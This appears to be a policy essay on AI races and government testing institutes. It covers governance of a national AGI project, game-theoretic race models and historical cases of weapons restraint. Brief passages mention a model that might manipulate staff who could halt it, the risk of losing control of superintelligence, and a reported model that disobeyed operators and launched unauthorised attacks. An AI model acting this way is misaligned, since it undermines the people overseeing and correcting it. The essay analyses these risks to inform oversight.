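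Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, the system that has carried critical intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Employees who thought their managers were ignoring a risk could take the dispute to a panel, staying anonymous if they wished by having someone else present their case.

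Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt runs, but thinks requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage.

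The project would also have fixed checkpoints before and after the main training run, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to new systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case to a civilian board of technical experts. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

The board would also decide how much risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the American nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. This partly answers Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about safety cases with no threshold to meet. But they wanted the public's representatives to set the threshold, whereas this board would be made up of experts.

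Other staff would audit the project, estimate the chance of catastrophe, track rival countries' progress and develop ways to verify an international agreement. The board would also limit how far AI systems could take over the project's own research.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. She thinks a single government project could pause more easily than a company, because it wouldn't have to worry about less careful American competitors. But it would still have foreign competitors, and she acknowledges that fear of them might tempt its leaders to go ahead after inconclusive tests. A government that had started the project to beat China would find it hardest to pause when it thought China was catching up.

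She recommends that the government fund the US AI Safety Institute properly before any project begins, so that good tests are ready. If the project is coming anyway, leaving the testers out would let people with less experience, or with more to gain from a finished product, decide when a model is too dangerous to develop further. Someone who fears a national AGI project could still see her recommendation as advice to build part of it in advance.

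Which view is right depends largely on how much power the testers would have. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board legal authority over the project's key decisions. The US testing centre has no such authority, and in June 2026 officials could stop its publications with an instruction. Testers who joined a national project on those terms could make its models more reliable and reassure the public, but could not halt the project.

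## Does better information slow a race or speed it up?

Researchers have studied this question with formal models, which use a few assumptions about the racers to calculate how much risk they would take. In the best-known model, a race becomes more dangerous as the racers learn more about who is ahead, but in later models it often becomes less dangerous. Government testers know something about who is ahead, but they mainly learn how dangerous AI is and how to reduce that danger.

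### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

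A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that e is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, a margin the paper calls Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing, and can work out its limit as follows:

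1. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − 0.2.
2. The laggard would then have a chance of just under s − 0.2 of a safe win, so overtaking is worth just under s − 0.2 to it.
3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5s to the laggard, because it values a rival's safe success at half its own.
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − 0.2 is more than 0.5s, which means that s is above 0.4.

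The leader keeps its safety at 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the laggard's enmity. The leader can be more cautious if its lead is bigger or its rival is less hostile. The formula uses the laggard's enmity because the leader cuts corners only to stop the laggard from overtaking.

### Three states of knowledge

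Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens on average if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum. For example, the maximum could be 1 and the two teams could be bitter rivals (e = 1).

If both teams know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead. The lead averages a third, the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1, so average safety is also a third and the average risk is about 67%.

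If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety raises that chance slightly, but also makes the AI more dangerous in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety is 0.5, so the risk is 50%. The paper describes AI research in 2013 as close to this case, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

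In the third case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety again averages a third and the risk is again 67%. Knowing its own capability makes each team more dangerous, but also knowing its rival's makes no further difference to the average risk.

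That last result is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. The table applies the paper's formulas to two other situations. In the last row, complete safety slows a team only half as much.

| Average risk of disaster with two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Milder rivals (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
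| Bitter rivals with cheaper safety (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Learning each other's position makes the race safer between milder rivals but more dangerous between bitter rivals when safety requires less sacrifice. The paper's summary, that extra information increases the risk, is therefore too simple. Complete ignorance is the safest state in the model, but governments that already track their own industry's progress can't return to it.

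The difference between the last two columns comes from who takes risks. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, teams take risks in close races, even when both are strong. An institute could therefore increase the risk by reporting a narrow gap between American and Chinese models, or reduce it by reporting a wide one.

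### Luck and the chance to respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and uses a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, its chance of winning is about 55% when m is 1 and 77% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, that chance approaches the certainty that Armstrong and colleagues assume.

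When luck plays a large part in deciding the winner (a low m), openness is often safer, because a state that is slightly behind gains little by cutting corners and both states can be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, knowing only one's own capability becomes safer at m = 6. They agree with the earlier paper that a state that doesn't know its own capability never takes more risk than one that does.

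The switch can make little difference to the risk. If luck played no part in the same example, the risk would be about 49% under the earlier paper's formulas, whether or not the states knew each other's capability.

The article illustrates its results with historical races, including the "missile gap", in which the United States overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Sputnik is its example of a close race made public. President Eisenhower had given speed little priority, but after the Soviet launch in October 1957 the United States hurried and put its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Four cases chosen to match four predictions are weak evidence, and South Africa may have had no neighbour able to race it.

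Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. AI companies know much more about how to improve their models than they did in 2013, which suggests that publicity about a close race is becoming more dangerous. But they still surprise one another, so luck still plays a part.

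In both models the racers choose their safety level once, whereas real governments can slow down, see what their rival does and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further AI gets ahead of that research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If a company can hide new AI models until it releases them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating on a slowdown becomes more tempting. Greater openness about unreleased AI models therefore makes restraint easier.

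The same economists' *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a company which stops can't start again. If each company sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profits, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Openness can also make the race worse when the companies only partly trust each other, because faster detection tempts each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. The authors think both models might apply to the United States and China.

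These papers support building expertise in checking what a rival is doing, which Barnett's plan for monitored data centres would require. Pre-release access is less useful for this, because it gives China no way to know whether American companies have slowed down.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether a race to superintelligence makes sense even if its supporters are right about the stakes. They say the case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and say that three dangers follow.

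The first is war, since a rival that felt threatened might attack an American project before it was finished, as in the MAIM deterrence scheme. The United States could avoid an attack if the rival didn't understand superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. If the rival can steal the research by spying, it can keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

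The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its own country's army. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or step in. But sudden improvement would leave developers the least time to work out how to control the AI.

The third argument is that the few people who controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, so a project meant to protect democracy could make a coup easier. This should worry the public, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be one of those in control.

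Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn it into a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the country would need to be more than 50% sure. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the country would race however good the inspections were.

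The argument therefore depends on how bad it would be to win the race. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and someone who thinks it very unlikely could reasonably reject their numbers. They also limit their argument to superintelligence that arrives suddenly and gives a decisive advantage. Much of what the American government is doing now, such as buying the latest models for its armed forces, doesn't depend on that assumption, so their argument doesn't apply to it.

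Another example in the paper shows how both kinds of knowledge could affect the decision. Suppose American officials are about to build superintelligence and put the risk of losing control of it at 10%. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. An official concerned only with national survival would build it. But the decision would reverse if better intelligence cut the Chinese figure to 5%, or if better testing showed that the risk of losing control was 30%.

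### Putting knowledge of danger into the model

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, but much of the work of testing institutes is trying to find this out. The earlier two-team example, with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and a 60% risk, can show what difference the institutes' findings might make.

Suppose first that officials learn that a disaster would be worse than they thought. They had valued winning at 100, a rival's safe win at 50 and a disaster at 0. The rival's win was 50 points worse than winning, half the 100-point gap between winning and a disaster, so e was 0.5. If they now rate a disaster at −100, the rival's win is still 50 points worse than winning, but a disaster is 200 points worse. That lowers e to 0.25, even though they like their rival no better than before. The leader can now keep its safety at 0.8, and the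 risk falls from 60% to 20%.

It helps just as much if researchers find a way to get the same protection for half the loss of speed. The leader can again keep its safety at 0.8, and the risk is again 20%. The leader gives up as much speed as before but gets twice the safety. With both changes, it could maintain complete safety.

Some findings would have the opposite effect. A test showing that AI can take over computer networks might convince officials that losing to a rival would be catastrophic. If that raised e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%.

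It also matters who learns about the danger. Suppose the laggard thinks cutting corners is only half as dangerous as it really is. It would rather drop every precaution than lose, so the leader has to keep its safety down to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the real risk is 80%. Telling only the leader the truth might not change this, because the laggard would still be willing to drop its precautions. If American developers are ahead, American testers may therefore reduce the risk more by convincing Chinese officials of the danger than by convincing American ones.

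Other models predict effects in the same direction. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take at least as much care when a disaster would harm them more. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger and faster safety research both make it easier for rivals to slow down together. But even with very fast safety research, each company may keep racing because it expects the other to.

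*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that fear a disaster more than defeat. Each either pauses or races, and if a country wins by racing, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. Suppose that the two are equally capable, that the winner takes everything and that luck plays a small part. By the paper's formulas, both countries race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

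When one country is stronger than another, the leader may pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues don't model countries that hold different beliefs about the danger. They think governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the creation of safety institutes as evidence. That evidence looks weaker now that the United States has renamed its institute twice and says it intends to win the race.

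The largest doubt about all these models is whether people respond to danger as calmly as the formulas assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

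Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful, on average, than those facing 60%. They were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. This suggests that telling officials how dangerous AI is may do little if they are more worried about falling behind. But the researchers found the effects of position and of the opponent's behaviour only after their planned tests had failed. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt both sides. Volunteers playing for themselves may also not behave like governments, which can take advice and negotiate.

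### Warnings that give away progress

A company that publishes a safety warning can also reveal its progress to rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds a dangerous ability in its AI and must decide whether to publish the evidence. Publishing helps defenders protect themselves. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a competitor may conclude that it is falling behind. The danger also gives the competitor a reason to be careful, so the competitor speeds up only if the news of progress affects it more than the news of danger.

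Companies react to one another's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In a numerical example, companies get a moderate outside reward for publishing warnings, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of them. Advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they publish 18% of their dangerous findings, compared with 28% for other companies. The warnings still make an accident slightly less likely, because the extra protection lowers the risk more than the competitor's haste raises it. With a larger reward, the competitor speeds up after every warning and the risk rises. With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the company would suffer from an accident too and publishes only when it expects the benefit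 to outweigh the harm.

That reassurance doesn't apply to a government institute, which loses no customers when a company speeds up and may gain attention or money from alarming results. It may also publish routinely. In Ding's example, if an institute published every dangerous finding, the competitor would speed up every time and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Giving the same findings confidentially to the same defenders would lower the chance by 0.6 points, and by 0.4 points even if secrecy cut the defensive benefit by a third.

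The sizes of these effects depend on invented numbers, but the effects are a reason to give defenders the evidence first when a test reveals an important advance. They are a weaker reason for the American order to stop publishing, because the testing centre's reports on Chinese models disclosed no secret American progress.

In this model, a warning sets off a race only if it reveals that the developer is ahead. If weak and strong AI systems were equally likely to disobey their operators, a competitor would learn nothing about the developer's progress from a report of disobedience and would have no new reason to hurry. An institute could then publish such findings more safely than hacking scores. But disobedience and skill may be hard to separate. For example, a competitor could have read the British institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks as a sign of greater skill as well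 as a fault.

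## Have better-informed security establishments shown more restraint?

Better-informed security establishments have sometimes shown more restraint. American governments decided against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and gave up germ weapons in 1969, after experts had found little military reason to do otherwise. But President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against his scientific advisers' advice, and in 1957 a panel of experts urged a huge build-up of missiles. Recent experiments with officers and officials mostly measure whether people trust AI the right amount, not whether they hold back.

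### The Gaither report and the missile gap

Two of the best-documented cases concern intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), before and after the United States could count the Soviet Union's.

In 1957 President Eisenhower wanted a second opinion on how to get earlier warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians from it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The outside experts he appointed, led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, went well beyond that question. In November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, they recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending about $44 billion over five years, roughly half of it on fallout shelters. They feared the danger would peak around 1961, when a surprise missile attack might leave the United States unable to retaliate in strength. Eisenhower rejected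 most of the plan, but its contents leaked, and Democrats including John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap".

The experts were eminent but had very little evidence. The CIA had no case officers in the Soviet Union at the time, according to Gene Poteat, a retired CIA scientist who spoke at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Intelligence agencies also estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, not how many they probably would.

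American analysts had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots repeatedly flew the same aircraft past foreign observers, and some analysts came to expect a fleet of 500. CIA economists then proved that Soviet factories could not build nearly that many. But as the journalist Fred Kaplan told the same audience, other analysts decided the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500.

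Photographs from U-2 spy planes and, from August 1960, satellites gradually settled the matter. In the table, the 1960 forecasts come from an internal intelligence memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual number comes from Kaplan.

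| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 |
| September 1961 | The other agencies | 10–25 |
| Decades later | Historians | 4 |

The new evidence was not all reassuring. It confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The agencies also expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963.

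Analysts found the low numbers hard to accept. Kaplan said that nearly everyone in the intelligence agencies believed Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a first strike, and a few dozen missiles could not do that. The Air Force also had a financial reason to dissent, because a larger Soviet force justified a larger American one.

The evidence affected that autumn's budget. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, proposed adding 100 Minuteman ICBMs to the 600 already on order. The Air Force wanted another 600, while the Army and Navy chiefs also suggested 100, as he recorded in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The services' full requests would have added $9.7 billion to his five-year total of $31.3 billion for strategic forces.

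Most of the advisers who reviewed the plan for Kennedy thought even McNamara's proposed force was larger than the military needed, according to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. They noticed that his arguments against a bigger force also applied to his own. For example, he wanted 41 Polaris submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities, when the 29 already planned could threaten about 150. They cited the latest intelligence and asked whether an American build-up might provoke a Soviet one. They also warned that the public had come to believe that security required ever more missiles.

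One of these advisers was Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had sat on the Gaither panel four years earlier. He now thought a few hundred long-range missiles would be enough. His views on arms control had been changing anyway, but he is one of the period's clearest examples of someone becoming more restrained as the evidence improved.

Before Sputnik, Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. The general in charge of the bomber force wanted 10,000. McNamara eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and one Pentagon adviser later explained that the figure was chosen because it was a round number. Better information gave civilian officials good arguments against the Air Force, and the American force was probably smaller as a result. But officials still built far more missiles than their own analysis could justify, largely because Congress expected it.

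Publishing the accurate information that had calmed American officials may have alarmed Soviet leaders, which also complicates the case for openness. According to the historian Tim Naftali, another speaker at the JFK Library, Soviet records show that Nikita Khrushchev knew he was behind and bluffed because he feared the Americans would exploit his weakness. A Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs had access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could tell that the bluff was working. In October 1961 American officials announced that they were ahead. Some historians think this exposure helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

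### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That autumn the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to develop a much more powerful hydrogen bomb, the "Super". In a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission said the bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

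Nobody had a hydrogen bomb design that was known to work. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only building and exploding one would show whether it worked. All eight members at the October meeting advised against developing it. Six of them saw a chance to set "some limitations on the totality of war" by example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further and called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Members argued that an American programme would not stop the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

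The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it told the commission that it was "not satisfied" with the scale at which the country was producing nuclear material, and it wanted more atomic weapons for battlefield use.

The commission split, while the Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953.

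Whether Truman was wrong is still disputed. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. He thought America's large atomic bombs would have kept it safe while it caught up with any Soviet breakthrough. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since York's argument didn't depend on Stalin holding back.

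The advisers' opposition also weakened as they learned more. The committee's restraint in 1949 had rested partly on doubt about whether the bomb was possible, and in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam removed that doubt by finding a design that looked certain to work. Oppenheimer later testified that the design was "technically sweet", and that people go ahead with such a thing and argue about what to do with it afterwards. This is good evidence for the fear that experts and officials want a technology more once they see how powerful it is.

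### Tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official say that it might be a good idea to use a nuclear weapon now and then, to keep the other side guessing. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports recurring talk in the Pentagon of using nuclear weapons to block mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. Dyson belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who spent their summers working on military problems for the government. He and three colleagues were appalled and decided to study the idea.

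*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a classified report by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, was deliberately unemotional. It assessed the military effects of using nuclear weapons, assuming the war stayed within the region. It covered which targets American weapons could destroy and what would happen if the Soviet Union or China supplied nuclear weapons to the other side. An appendix worked through attacks on an American helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang. A nuclear exchange would have hurt the Americans more, because they depended on crowded bases and ports while their enemy moved in small groups through forest.

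The scientists concluded that the political effects of using tactical nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*. They expected condemnation across most of Asia, deep division at home and perhaps the loss of the treaty with Japan.

No president used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the study seems to deserve little credit for that. Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* reports that the study found no military advantage that would outweigh the political damage of using the weapons. But the scientists say, in the summary reproduced by the Nautilus Institute, that military experts and the public already widely shared this opinion. The study gave officials better reasons for a view that most of them already held.

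The study also did not stop military planning. In 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the American base at Khe Sanh, commanders secretly began preparing to move nuclear weapons within reach. President Johnson cancelled the plan, code-named Fracture Jaw, as soon as he discovered it, according to the defence website 19FortyFive. The commanders belonged to the same security establishment that had received the JASON report a year earlier, but the restraint came from the president, who had to answer for the political consequences.

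### Germ weapons in Washington and Moscow

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, the United States had an arsenal of germ weapons but had not recently reviewed its purpose. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review that April, partly because Congress was growing hostile. The previous year, a nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep. In May the White House ordered officials from several departments to examine chemical and biological weapons. A panel of the president's science advisers studied them too, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his own papers to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser.

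The experts did not conclude that germ weapons would fail. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could infect people across a very large area. But their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need for them. Meselson also argued that they could give a small, poor country a cheap means of mass killing. The United States therefore had more to lose than to gain from showing others that they worked. The science advisers recommended giving up the weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some capability, but Laird did not support them.

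On 25 November Nixon renounced germ weapons and ordered officials to plan the destruction of the stockpile. National Security Decision Memorandum 35, which put his decision into effect, allowed defensive research to continue. He kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation but promised not to use them first, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The same review informed his decisions on both kinds of weapons, and he gave up the ones the government could most easily do without.

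Soviet leaders also had expert advice. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a rising figure in the Academy of Sciences, told them that genetic engineering could produce more effective germ weapons and that the Soviet Union was falling behind the West in biology. If they followed it, his advice would also bring money to biology, which had suffered badly under Stalin. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty, the Soviet Union set up a secret network of supposedly civilian institutes, known as Biopreparat, to develop germ weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

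These leaders understood what biology could offer them better than they understood their rival. Alibek and his colleagues never believed that Nixon had ended the American programme. Convincing proof that he had might have weakened the case for the Soviet one, but the technical opportunity Ovchinnikov was offering would still have been attractive.

### What separates the cases

The table compares three things that might explain why some governments held back: who raised the question, how useful the weapon looked, and whether advisers lost their positions for giving unwelcome advice.

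| Case | Who raised the question | How useful the weapon looked | What was decided | What became of the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The Atomic Energy Commission | Very, if it worked | Truman overruled them and went ahead | Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 |
| Gaither report, 1957 | The president, but about civil defence | Very | Eisenhower rejected most of the build-up | Several later held senior posts under Kennedy |
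| Missile gap, 1960–61 | The president and defense secretary | Very, but fewer seemed necessary | McNamara slowed the build-up | They kept their posts |
| Vietnam, 1966–68 | The scientists themselves | Hardly at all | Johnson did not use nuclear weapons | They went on advising the Pentagon |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | The defense secretary | Little, for a nuclear power | Nixon gave them up | They kept their posts |
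| Soviet germ weapons, 1970s | Scientists, among others | Very, with new techniques | The programme expanded in secret | Ovchinnikov rose in the Academy |

**Who raised the question** explains little about whether restraint followed. Officials asked for both the 1969 review and the hydrogen bomb advice, and scientists acted on their own initiative in both the JASON study and the Soviet programme. Whether the people asking are ready to accept the answer may matter more. Laird already had political reasons to want to leave germ warfare, whereas the commission's question about the hydrogen bomb divided Washington from the start.

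The advisers' job security can't explain the decisions either, because Oppenheimer still chaired his committee when Truman overruled it. But his treatment in 1954 probably affected later advice. Officials used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, among other charges, to argue that he was a security risk. Advisers who had exaggerated the Soviet threat in 1957 suffered nothing comparable. A government scientist comparing the two episodes would have concluded that it was safer to warn of a rival's strength than to advise against a weapon.

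A weapon's usefulness best distinguishes the cases where governments showed restraint from those where they didn't. Governments gave up weapons that added little to what they already had and pursued the ones that promised a new advantage. The missile gap is a partial exception. Missiles looked extremely useful, but new evidence about the rival, rather than about the weapon, still led officials to order fewer than the armed services wanted.

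This pattern suggests that tests of hacking skill are unlikely to restrain governments, because a high score makes a model look useful. The cases of 1967 and 1969 are a better guide to what might happen when testers find that a system is unreliable, or that its spread would help weaker adversaries more than the testers' own country.

Restraint also depended on whether a country could safely hold back if its rival did not. The United States could stop making germ weapons, or refrain from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, without the Soviet Union gaining much. But Truman's military advisers thought a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would be intolerable. Officials who believe the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others are likely to see AI as Truman saw the hydrogen bomb.

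The Gaither report of 1957 is hard to classify because expert advice and good information, which often come together, supported different policies. The panel urged a build-up, which counts against the idea that experts make governments cautious. But Eisenhower had seen secret U-2 photographs and was better informed than most of the people alarmed by the report. He resisted their demands, although this hurt him somewhat politically, which supports the view that good evidence helps a leader show restraint.

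None of these comparisons can prove much, because people chose the cases after they knew how each one ended. Writers who favour restraint tend to cite Nixon, and those who fear a race tend to cite Oppenheimer. Five of the six cases are American, partly because the United States has opened more of its archives. Historians also can't count cases that left no public record, such as an expert talking a general out of a bad idea before anyone wrote it down, or helping to start a programme that is still secret. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of expert advice from other differences, including the president, the rival and the mood of Congress. A fairer test would list every major weapon that a government considered over some period, record what its advisers knew about each, and only then look up what it decided.

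### Experiments with officers and officials

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide who gets which information. But most experiments on military AI measure calibrated trust, which means relying on a system about as much as its accuracy justifies.

Calibrated trust in automated systems can prevent mistakes without making an army more restrained. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's computer. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries caused two fatal accidents, partly because their operators relied on automated systems that had misidentified aircraft. Better calibrated trust might have prevented all of these deaths, by making the Vincennes crew trust its computer more and the Patriot operators trust their systems less. But it can also make an army more aggressive, because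 an officer who correctly trusts a good targeting system can attack more targets more quickly.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person had up to ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

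People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that people learn its limits as they learn more. If officials behave similarly, a short briefing on AI might make them rely on it more than they would with no briefing, and only deeper expertise would make them careful.

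The top end of that curve is less certain than the rest because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. The measure also counts every change of answer, including sensible ones, so a lower rate isn't always better. The experiment involved members of the public, not officials.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice for themselves.

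| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake, but just as likely to ignore it when it was right. They had scored much higher on tests of AI knowledge, yet in a statistical analysis that also accounted for age, sex and skill at the task, being a cadet predicted who made the mistake, while knowledge of AI did not. Military training or the kind of person West Point admits may explain the difference. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The results are a good sign for how young officers will use AI, but weak evidence that expertise in AI explains the cadets' advantage.

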